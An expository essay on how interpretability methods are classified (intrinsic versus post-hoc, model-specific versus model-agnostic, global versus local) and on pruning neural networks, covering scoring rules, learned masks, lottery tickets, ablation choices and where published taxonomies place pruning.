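# Pruning and the Interpretability of Neural Networks: Intrinsic, Post-hoc and Model-agnostic Approaches

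## What do intrinsic, post-hoc, model-agnostic, global and local mean?

Interpretability researchers try to describe what a trained model computes in terms a person can understand. They usually classify their methods in three ways. Intrinsic interpretability comes from constraints on the model during training, while post-hoc methods analyse a model after training. Model-specific methods need access to the model's internals, while model-agnostic methods need only its inputs and outputs. A global explanation covers a model's behaviour in general, and a local explanation covers a single prediction.

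Pruning removes weights or larger parts from a neural network. Several groups of researchers have proposed it as a way to make networks understandable. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of what the parts are and what "understandable" might mean.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. It turns an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into an output, such as a score for each of the ten digits. The computation runs through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies every number it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant *b* (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took apart in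 *Zoom In* (2020), that function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With weights 0.5 and −1 and no bias, inputs 4 and 1 give an activation of 1. Inputs 1 and 2 give a sum of −1.5, so the activation is 0. Training adjusts the weights little by little so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down what the weights should compute.

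Image networks often use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article on visualising image networks, describes the result as a cube of activations. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, which is the detector applied at that position. Researchers often treat a whole channel as one unit. The weights that produce one channel form a filter. A filter with a 5×5 grid that reads 256 incoming channels has 6,400 weights, and a layer with 256 such filters has about 1.6 million.

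Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. Each token of the text (a word or a piece of one) has a list of numbers, *h*, to which successive layers add. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which mainly move information between positions in the text. Deleting a head therefore removes one term from the sum. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately.

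Anyone who has the weights can repeat every step of this arithmetic. But as Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and the weights interact in complex ways. At one multiplication per second, a million would take eleven and a half days. Someone who finished would have the network's prediction but still not know why it came out that way, because the effect of any one weight depends on the values that many others have produced.

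### What counts as understanding

Researchers do not agree on what interpretability is. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, adopt a common definition, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", but acknowledge that the field has not agreed on it. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three positions on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some researchers treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some treat explainability as a precondition of interpretability, and others use the two words as synonyms.

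People may want to know how a model works or why it produced a particular output, and a method may explain one without the other. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study with people from industry and academia, participants in 10 of 15 interviews tied interpretability to the model's inner workings, regardless of any specific output. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) discusses a rival definition by Miller, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. The first view leads people to look for interpretability in the weights and units, while on Miller's view a good account of why a bank turned down a loan might be enough. Because pruning acts on a network's internals, the most useful working definition here is close to the interviewees'. It defines an interpretability method as a procedure that describes a model's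 computation in terms a person can understand.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, framed the disagreement in terms that later authors adopted. He separated transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a trained model. He described three forms of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but Lipton wrote that no such guarantee was available for deep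 networks.

A model can have some of these properties and lack others, even if it is a type usually considered clear. Lipton's example is a linear model that relates vaccination to the risk of flu. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity, so the intuitive reading of that weight is fragile. Owen Shen's essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, gives a small example of decomposability reducing accuracy. Shen trained two decision trees of depth three to recognise handwritten digits. One used five easily named features, such as the width of the digit and the number of corners in its outline, and classified 33% of its training images correctly. The other used raw pixel values and reached 50%, but it is not clear why it splits on the pixels it does. This was a quick trial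 on one dataset with one hand-picked set of features, so it is weak evidence of how large the trade-off is in general.

A model's size affects its interpretability as much as its type does. Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a deep enough tree or a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. But he accepted that a sparse linear model, in which fitting has set most coefficients to zero, is easier to simulate than a dense one with the same inputs. Researchers hope that pruned networks will be easier to understand for similar reasons.

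Lipton compared post-hoc explanations with the reasons people give for their own decisions. The process that produces a decision may be distinct from the one that produces the explanation, but the explanation may still be useful. Post-hoc methods can explain an opaque model without reducing its accuracy, but they can also produce explanations that sound right and mislead. Such explanations lack faithfulness, which Madsen and colleagues describe as accurately reflecting the model's logic.

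### The three distinctions

**Intrinsic or post-hoc.** A model is intrinsically interpretable if training constrained it so that people can read it directly. The standard example is a short decision tree. A lender might use one to refuse applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income and who missed a payment in the past year, and those two conditions fully explain each refusal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for the same idea, including "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design".

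A post-hoc method is applied to a model that has already been trained. For example, the technique in *Feature Visualization* starts with random noise and alters it step by step to produce an image that strongly activates a chosen unit in an image network. Olah and colleagues used it on a family of units in InceptionV1, a network that was not designed for this kind of analysis. They believed the units were curve detectors, and the technique reliably produced curves. The photographs that activated the units most also contained curves at the expected angle. Finally, they set weights by hand based on their understanding of the mechanism, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

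The label "intrinsic" may be misleading for neural networks because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, designers often constrain only one part of the network and leave the rest opaque. For instance, older language models with attention compute a weighted sum whose weights are easy to read. But the items in that sum come from a recurrent network that can mix information from different words, so a large weight at one position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there mattered.

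**Model-specific or model-agnostic.** The search for a unit's preferred images is model-specific because it needs the unit's activations. Permutation importance is model-agnostic. It shuffles the values of one input feature, such as income, among the examples in a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the model could be a tree, a neural network or a system on someone else's server that the analyst can't inspect. Molnar considers this flexibility the main strength of agnostic methods, since an analyst can change the model and keep the method, or change the method and keep the model.

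Some methods are hard to classify as model-agnostic or model-specific. An attribution map (or saliency map) scores each pixel's contribution to a prediction, often by taking the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. This works for any differentiable model, whatever its architecture, but it requires more than the model's inputs and outputs. If "model-agnostic" means using only inputs and outputs, gradient maps are model-specific.

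A **global** explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while a **local** explanation describes a single prediction. For example, permutation importance is global when it measures how much a loan model relies on income across a dataset of applicants. For a refused applicant, a local explanation might be that the model would have approved the loan if their debts had been a fifth lower. The two explanations can emphasise different features and both be correct, because a feature that matters little on average can decide a particular case.

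Shen's digit classifiers illustrate the difference between global and local explanations. In a linear classifier, each digit has one weight per pixel, and displaying those weights as an image gives a rough picture of the digit that is valid for every input. For a convolutional network, Shen computed gradient maps for two images of a 3, and the maps differed. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may change such a map greatly. Molnar notes that a global method applied to a subset of the data explains a group or region, which falls between global and local.

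"Global" refers to the range of inputs an explanation covers, not to how much of the model it describes. The images that most strongly activate one unit are therefore a global description, even though they concern a tiny part of the network.

### Why two combinations are empty

The three distinctions are not independent. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, says that model-agnostic methods are post-hoc, because analysts apply them after training and without access to the model's weights or structure. It also says that interpreting an intrinsically interpretable model is always model-specific, because it means reading that model's own structure, such as the coefficients of a regression or the splits of a tree.

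By definition, no method can be both intrinsic and model-agnostic. This rules out two of the eight combinations, one global and one local. The other six all have familiar examples.

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic, model-specific** | All the splits of a short decision tree | One applicant's path through that tree |
| **Post-hoc, model-specific** | The preferred images of one unit in a network | A gradient-based attribution map for one image |
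| **Post-hoc, model-agnostic** | Permutation importance | The change that would have turned one loan refusal into an approval |

The reverse implications do not hold. A post-hoc method can depend on a model's internals, which is why the table has a middle row. An analyst can also use a post-hoc method on an intrinsically interpretable model, for example by computing permutation importance for the lender's tree. The labels therefore describe ways of understanding a model, and one model can support several.

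### Degrees of readability, and some blurred lines

Even "intrinsic" covers a wide range. Molnar separates three levels at which a model may be interpretable:

- The entire model. A small decision tree qualifies, as does a linear regression with few coefficients. Molnar would reserve this level for the very simplest models, if he would grant it at all.
- Parts of the model. Nobody can survey a regression with hundreds of features at once, but each coefficient still has a reading, and so does each rule in a huge decision list.
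- Individual predictions. Suppose a program classifies an image by finding the most similar images in its collection and returning their most common label. Showing those neighbours explains the prediction completely, however large the collection.

The first two levels roughly match Lipton's simulatability and decomposability. A claim that a network is "interpretable by design" may hold at one level and fail at the others, so it is vague unless it specifies the level.

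Molnar also gives cases in which his own categories blur. Logistic regression is a textbook interpretable model. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models with it and, as Lipton reports, cites interpretability as a motive. The model is linear in the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Few people think in log-odds, so readers have to transform a coefficient to understand it. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds by e^β₁, which is about 2 for β₁ = 0.7. The effect on the probability also depends on the starting point. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to about 67%, but a probability of 95% only to about 97.4%. Calculating these effects on probability happens after training and works equally well for other models, so by the definitions it looks post-hoc.

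Boosted trees cross the line in the other direction. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, and people usually count it as opaque. If one limits every tree to a single split, however, each tree depends on only one feature. Collecting the trees that use the same feature turns the whole sum into

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

and an analyst can plot each fⱼ as a curve. Changing one training setting has made the model readable, though the number of trees may be the same as before. What went away was the interaction between features within a tree.

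Molnar's last example concerns Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features and normally count as model-agnostic. In a linear regression, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its value, minus the average of that product over the data. With a coefficient of 2, a value of 5 and an average value of 3, the Shapley value is 4. A calculation from the coefficient, which is intrinsic and model-specific, therefore gives the same number as a model-agnostic explainer. Molnar concludes that interpretability is a fuzzy concept and advises against becoming attached to any one approach. That seems right for practical work, but the exclusion in the table still holds in all three cases, because each involves two different procedures applied to the same model.

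### Units with several meanings

How much pruning could help us understand a network depends largely on whether the network's parts have separate functions, and often they do not. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that strongly activate it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and they found no subtle property that these share. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*. Polysemantic units also make weights harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that cannot be considered individually.

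One explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. ("Feature" here means a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout, and no longer a column in a table.) Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, picture each feature *i* as a direction Wᵢ in the space of activations, and the activation as the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength xᵢ. If all directions have length one, a later layer can recover feature *j* by taking a dot product:

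Wⱼ · (x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …) = xⱼ + (the sum of xᵢ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ) over all other features i)

The part in brackets is interference, which is zero when the directions are at right angles to one another. Only *n* directions can be at right angles to one another in *n* dimensions, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a network that tolerates a little interference can store far more directions.

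Whether the bargain pays depends on how often features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With features that were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. The pairs show why rarity helps. When one member of a pair is present, the reading for its opposite comes out negative, and ReLU sets it to zero. Trouble arises only when both are present, which at 80% absence happens for 4% of inputs if the features occur independently. (Researchers call such rarely occurring features "sparse". Sparsity of weights, the share of weights that are zero, is a separate matter.)

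The experiment proves that superposition can happen in a small artificial setting, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for every feature to have its own. Researchers have therefore observed polysemantic units directly, but superposition is only one possible cause. Whatever the cause, these units complicate pruning, because deleting the unit for cat faces and car fronts disturbs the recognition of both, and keeping it for cats also keeps its response to cars.

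## How does pruning work, and what does it leave behind?

To prune a network is to set some of its weights to zero and keep the rest. Write θ for the full list of weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones as long as θ, and the pruned network is

f(x; m ⊙ θ)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A 1 keeps a weight and a 0 deletes it, and the part that survives is a subnetwork. Methods differ in how they choose m and in whether they let θ change afterwards. For anyone who wants to understand the original network, the treatment of θ turns out to matter at least as much as the choice of m.

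### What can be removed

The smallest part that pruning can remove is a single weight. The unit that received input through that weight remains, with one fewer input. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) removed most of the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the network kept the same number of units. This method is called unstructured pruning because the weights it sets to zero can be anywhere in the network.

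Structured pruning removes whole groups of weights, such as a filter. Deleting a 5×5 filter with 256 input channels removes its 6,400 weights and its output channel. Every filter in the next layer then loses the weights it applied to that channel, which removes another 6,400 weights if that layer has 256 filters of size 5×5. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) chose to remove filters rather than individual weights because they wanted speed. In VGG-16, another image classifier, the fully connected layers (where every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer) can hold 90% of the parameters but do less than 1% of the arithmetic. Deleting weights there saves memory but almost no time, and scattered zeros in the convolutional layers are useful only with special software. Removing whole filters leaves smaller, ordinary layers that don't need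 such software.

A kernel is larger than a single weight and smaller than a filter. It is the small grid of weights that links one channel to one channel of the next layer. Deleting a kernel cuts that connection and leaves both channels in place. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) pruned kernels in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* because they wanted diagrams with channels as nodes and kernels as the lines between them.

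In a transformer the natural group is the attention head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch ξ, set to 1 or 0, in front of each head's output:

Attn = ξ₁·head₁ + ξ₂·head₂ + … + ξₙ·headₙ

### Scoring the parts

A network has too many possible masks for researchers to try them all. VGG-16, for example, has 4,224 convolutional channels (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016, *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*), so there are 2⁴²²⁴ ways to keep or delete them. Researchers instead score each part and delete those with the lowest scores.

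Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, a paper from the end of the 1980s, started with the obvious score:

relevance of unit i = (error without unit i) − (error with unit i)

They wanted partly to understand the network, which they wrote looks like "a big pile of goo" when opened up. They hoped that trimming the least relevant units would leave something simple enough to state as a few rules. The score is slow to compute because it takes one run through the training set for every unit. For VGG-16, that means 4,224 runs before the first deletion. Most later scores estimate the same quantity with less computation.

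The cheapest guess is the weight's magnitude, |w|. For a filter, Li and colleagues add up the magnitudes of all its weights:

score of filter j = Σ |w|, over every weight w in filter j

Choosing which filters to delete by the size of their weights requires no data. Filters with small weights tend to produce weak activations, and in experiments, deleting the smallest filters worked better than deleting random ones or the largest.

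But magnitude can mislead in both directions. Mozer and Smolensky explain that a unit with large outgoing weights may still matter little, because its effects cancel, because the units it feeds are already near their maximum, or because its activation hardly varies. They trained a small network on four inputs. Input A alone was enough to determine the answer, while input B had a correlation of 0.6 with the answer. B got a substantial weight (1.23, against 3.15 for A), but removing B did almost no harm. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced the Optimal Brain Surgeon method, notes that small weights can also be necessary for low error. In some layers, there are no small filters to prune. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018) reports that most filters in the last convolutional layer of the network ResNet-18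 had norms between 0.8 and 1.0, so even the smallest contributed a good deal.

A better guess uses the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Training already computes the gradient ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L changes as the weight w changes. If the loss were a straight line in w, moving w to zero would change it by

ΔL ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

With w = 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2, the estimate is −0.1. The first-order score is its absolute value, |w · ∂L/∂w|. Molchanov and colleagues score a whole channel or unit with activation h the same way, using |h · ∂L/∂h|. One forward and one backward pass per example are enough to score every part of the network.

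Taking the absolute value before averaging keeps the estimates for different examples from cancelling, as they otherwise would in a trained network, because training stops roughly where the average gradient is zero. If deleting a part would raise the loss by 0.3 on one example and lower it by 0.3 on another, the plain average is 0 even though the part affects the loss on both, while the average of the absolute values is 0.3. Michel and colleagues, who scored heads by the gradient with respect to the switch ξ, found that taking the absolute value was crucial.

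The straight-line estimate can be wrong because deleting a unit is a large step. Mozer and Smolensky found an example in a network with two hidden units, trained on a rule with one exception. One unit handled the rule, which gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right, and the other handled the exception. The rule unit should have scored higher, but the first-order score computed with squared error was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. This happened because the gradient of squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target, and the network had learned the rule's cases best. With absolute error, the scores were 1.49 and 0.17, which is the right order.

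Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, went to the next term. Near a trained network's current weights, a set of changes δu₁, δu₂, … to the parameters changes the error E by

δE = Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ (over all i ≠ j) + higher terms

where the g's are the gradients and the h's are second derivatives, which measure how sharply the error curves. They made three assumptions:

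- Training has converged, so the gradients are zero and the first sum vanishes.
- The effect of deleting several parameters is the sum of their separate effects, so the sum over pairs vanishes.
- The error is nearly quadratic, so the higher terms vanish.

Deleting parameter k means a change of −uₖ. What remains is its score, or saliency:

sₖ = hₖₖ uₖ² / 2

Optimal Brain Damage deletes a weight of 1.0 with a curvature of 0.5 before a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200, because the larger weight has the lower score (0.25 versus 1).

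Le Cun and colleagues tested deletion by saliency on a network of about 2,600 parameters that read handwritten digits. It raised the error much less than deletion by magnitude, and random deletion raised the error so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual error well for about the first 800 deletions, some 30% of the parameters, but after that the prediction was too low. They attributed part of the gap to ignoring interactions between pairs of parameters, which *Second order derivatives for network pruning* also criticizes. Deleting two parameters together can raise the error a lot even if deleting either one alone barely changes it, and a score computed one parameter at a time doesn't measure this.

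### Learning the mask

One can also let training choose the mask, by minimising

L(f(x; m ⊙ θ)) + λ · (number of ones in m)

The first term is the task loss, and the second is a penalty of λ for every part kept. If λ is 0.01, a part is kept only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.01. Because this approach optimises the mask as a whole, it can in principle account for interactions between parts.

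An L0 penalty counts a network's nonzero weights, while an L1 penalty adds up their magnitudes. A weight of 3 adds 300 times as much to an L1 penalty as a weight of 0.01, but L0 penalizes both equally. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses L0 for a model of how materials respond to load, on the grounds that many active parameters can make the learned response harder to interpret.

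The difficulty is that a mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, since nothing lies between keeping a part and deleting it. Louizos (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got round this with random gates. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) writes out the calculation for a gate z, which starts from a random number u between 0 and 1:

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

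z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second line stretches that range, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, any s below about 0.08 gives a gate of exactly 0, and any s above about 0.92 gives a gate of exactly 1. Training adjusts α, which changes how likely a gate is to be 0 or 1. The penalty becomes λ times the *expected* number of nonzero gates, which changes smoothly with α, so ordinary gradient descent works.

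### Removing parts in rounds

Pruning usually lowers a network's accuracy at first. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) describes what became the standard method: training the network, deleting the weights below a threshold, and retraining the rest. Without the retraining, accuracy drops sharply. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that in the 2015 paper's experiments, repeating this cycle worked better than doing all the pruning at once.

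If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, 0.8ⁿ of the original weights remain after n rounds. That is 80% after one round, 64% after two and 16.8% after eight. Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 on this schedule. The network matched its original accuracy with as few as 16.8% of its weights, but was about one percentage point less accurate with 10%.

Pruning in rounds helps because scores go out of date. A weight that looked useless while its neighbours were present may become important once they are gone. The survey credits this observation to a 2016 paper by Guo and colleagues. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) makes the same point about attention heads and recomputes every score as heads are removed.

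Even if 17% of the weights are enough, training a network of that size from the start often gives worse results. Li and colleagues pruned ResNet-56, an image classifier, and after retraining it misclassified 6.94% of test images. A network with the same pruned architecture, trained from scratch, misclassified 8.69%.

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the starting values make the difference. They conjectured that a large random network contains small subnetworks that happen to start with weights well suited to learning, and they called these winning tickets. Their procedure for finding one is short:

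1. Give the network random weights θ₀ and keep a copy.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the smallest weights, which fixes a mask m.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀ and train f(x; m ⊙ θ₀).

Pruning in rounds means retraining the network after each pruning, then pruning it again. "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" applied this method to a network of 266,000 weights that classified handwritten digits, removing 20% of the remaining weights each round. The subnetwork with 21.1% of the weights learned fastest, reaching its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy was slightly above the full network's with 13.5% of the weights left, and equal to it again with 3.6% left.

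Frankle and Carbin also kept the masks but drew new random starting weights. These networks fell below the original accuracy once 21.1% of the weights were left, whereas the winning tickets did so only at 2.9%. So the mask alone doesn't explain the success. It is less clear how far this generalises. Frankle and Carbin used only small image datasets, and on deeper networks such as VGG-19 they found winning tickets only if the learning rate rose gradually at the start of training. Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights, be retrained from new random values and still match the original. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but argued that the starting values begin to matter only under heavier pruning. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency and scalability as open problems.

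### Compression or masking

The methods in the last few paragraphs all involve retraining, which changes the network. Li and colleagues create a new model with fewer filters, copy the remaining weights into it, and train it for another 40 passes through the data. On VGG-16, this removed 64% of the parameters and lowered the error from 6.75% to 6.60%. The compression succeeded, but retraining changed the surviving weights, so the new network may reach the same answers in a different way. Lottery ticket pruning goes further and discards the trained values altogether. Whether an explanation of the pruned network also holds for the original therefore has to be tested separately.

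Masking keeps the original in view. The weights stay frozen, and each one either keeps its trained value or becomes zero. Hamblin and colleagues write this as a constraint on every parameter,

new θⱼ ∈ {θⱼ, 0}

and adopt it so that whatever they extract was already present in the network. Michel and colleagues likewise removed heads from trained models without retraining. A mask of this kind is evidence about which parts of an existing network matter for some behaviour. It usually preserves the behaviour less well than a retrained network of the same size would, because nothing is allowed to compensate for the missing parts.

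The same scores can be used for both compression and masking, with small changes. Hamblin and colleagues replace the loss with the activation of one chosen channel, so they keep the parts that channel depends on and may remove parts the rest of the network depends on. They also tested a variant that recomputes the first-order score as it deletes parts, without retraining, because a score computed in the full network measures importance in that network and not in the sparse one that remains. Learned gates can also serve both purposes. Louizos trained the gates and the weights together, which is compression. Training the gates with the same penalty but with the weights frozen would give masking.

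### What to put in place of a removed part

Removing a unit while the weights stay frozen means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value matters. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the activation's average over a dataset.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose a unit outputs 5 whatever the input is. It carries no information about the input, and mean ablation changes nothing. Zero ablation removes the 5 that downstream units were tuned to receive, and may wreck the output. Someone who used zero ablation would conclude that the unit is important. The network does rely on the constant, but the unit doesn't detect anything. Mozer and Smolensky noted that a unit with nearly constant activation could be replaced by a bias on the units it feeds.

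A network with three hidden units is small enough to check by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ + 0.2 h₃

The network outputs "yes" if y exceeds 0.5. In effect, it computes whether x₁ is 1, and does so twice. Each unit is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, so its mean is 0.5. If we keep only h₁, mean ablation replaces the other units with their means, which gives y = h₁ + 0.5 + 0.1.

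| x₁, x₂ | Full network | Keep h₁, others zero | Keep h₁, others at mean | Keep h₁ and h₂, h₃ at mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 (no) | 0 (no) | 0.6 (yes) | 0.1 (no) |
| 0, 1 | 0.2 (no) | 0 (no) | 0.6 (yes) | 0.1 (no) |
| 1, 0 | 2 (yes) | 1 (yes) | 1.6 (yes) | 2.1 (yes) |
| 1, 1 | 2.2 (yes) | 1 (yes) | 1.6 (yes) | 2.1 (yes) |

Under zero ablation, either h₁ or h₂ alone preserves all four answers. Under mean ablation, h₁ alone fails because the frozen h₂ and h₃ contribute 0.6 between them and push every answer to "yes". Keeping h₁ and h₃ also fails, since the input (0, 1) gives 0.7. The smallest set that works under mean ablation is h₁ and h₂. The subnetwork one finds in the same network therefore depends on the ablation used.

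Zero is a value that the units take, but it means "x₁ is off", so using it favours the answer "no". The mean, 0.5, avoids that bias, but no unit in this network ever outputs it.

### Sufficient and necessary

The example also shows the difference between sufficiency and necessity, which are easy to confuse. A set of units is *sufficient* for a behaviour if the network keeps the behaviour when only that set is intact. A unit is *necessary* if removing it alone from the full network changes the behaviour.

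Under zero ablation, h₁ is sufficient but not necessary, because h₂ does the same job when h₁ is deleted. Under mean ablation, h₁ is necessary, because fixing it at 0.5 changes the answer for (0, 1) to "yes", but we have already seen that it is not sufficient. A researcher who masks the network with zeros and ends up with h₁ has found one subnetwork whose answer matches x₁, but the result doesn't rule out a second. Whether the search returns h₁ or h₂ depends on how it breaks ties.

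One-at-a-time scores do worse. Under zero ablation, deleting any single unit leaves all four answers correct, so each unit looks unnecessary by that test. But deleting all three makes y always 0, which gets two of the four answers wrong. Deleting in rounds avoids this mistake because retesting h₂ after h₁ and h₃ are gone shows that it is now needed.

Much the same thing happens in real transformers. Michel and colleagues took a translation model with 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, and zeroed them one at a time. Only 8 of the removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it. Removing many heads together did more damage than these results would predict if the heads contributed independently. When they removed heads from across the whole model in order of their first-order scores, quality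 held up only until about 20% were gone, then dropped sharply. That 20% includes heads outside the encoder, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 8 in 96. For BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the limit was about 40%. They could also cut any one layer of BERT down to a single head without a significant loss, as long as the other layers stayed whole, so one head can be sufficient in its layer even though most heads are unnecessary when tested singly. In one layer of the translation model, however, keeping only the best head lowered the model's score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

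*Structured Network Pruning by Measuring Filter-wise Interactions* (Tang, Wei and Li, 2023) builds such interactions into the score. It rates each filter by its Shapley value, which is also used to divide a prediction among input features, and treats the filters of one layer as the players. The value averages what a filter adds to many different subsets of the others, not just to the full set. In the three-unit network, with zero ablation and the number of correct answers as the payoff, having no units gets 2 right and having all of them gets 4. The gain of 2 splits into 1 for h₁, 1 for h₂ and 0 for h₃. This split is consistent with the formulas, whereas deleting one unit at a time gave 0 for all three. Three units have only 8 subsets, but a layer of 256 filters has 2²⁵⁶, so the value has to be estimated for layers of realistic size.

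## Which category does pruning belong to?

Researchers who classify interpretability methods disagree about where to put pruning, and some put it in several categories. One reason is that most people who prune networks aren't trying to explain them. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the growing amounts of energy and computation that deep learning requires. Researchers prune at different times, remove single weights or whole filters, and do so for purposes that range from saving memory to finding out how a network recognises cats, so a category that fits one use may not fit another.

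### Where published taxonomies put it

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho et al., 2022) reviews more than 300 works, most of them on the internals of neural networks. It sorts methods first by the part of the network they help to explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations), then by whether researchers use them during training (intrinsic) or afterwards (post-hoc). Pruning appears in both the intrinsic and post-hoc categories. Under subnetworks, the review lists sparsity as an intrinsic method, with pruning as one way to achieve it. Under weights, it lists learned masks as a post-hoc method. These masks typically delete as many of a classifier's weights as possible while preserving the classifier's performance on a subset of the data.

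Räuker and colleagues also mention pruning in their discussion of hazards. If a network performs almost as well without most of its weights, many of those weights are unimportant, and someone who interprets them may be studying something the network hardly uses. They distinguish *prunable* neurons, which ablation can remove, from *redundant* neurons, which can be removed only by reworking the weight matrices. In the three-unit network above, h₂ is redundant because it copies h₁. Deleting h₂ and doubling the weight on h₁ leaves every output unchanged.

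Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy sometimes separates related methods, but they accept this because they think how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to engineers than when it is used. Their division partly matches the difference between compression, which produces a new network, and masking, which leaves the original unchanged. But "intrinsic" is an odd label for some of the work they cite under sparsity. For example, Frankle and Bau deleted weights from ResNet-50 after training it.

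*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) uses the words "passive" and "active" instead. A passive method starts from a trained network and extracts rules or other understandable patterns from it. An active method changes the architecture or the training process beforehand to make the network more interpretable, most commonly by adding a penalty to the loss. A mask over frozen weights is passive, and training with a sparsity penalty is active if the aim is interpretability. Magnitude pruning with retraining fits neither description well, because it starts from a trained network, as a passive method does, but then changes the network and trains it again.

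Their treatment of local and global explanations suits pruning better. They describe a range from local to global, with "semi-local" explanations of groups of similar inputs in between. A mask chosen to preserve the recognition of dogs would be semi-local, since it covers many predictions but not everything the classifier does.

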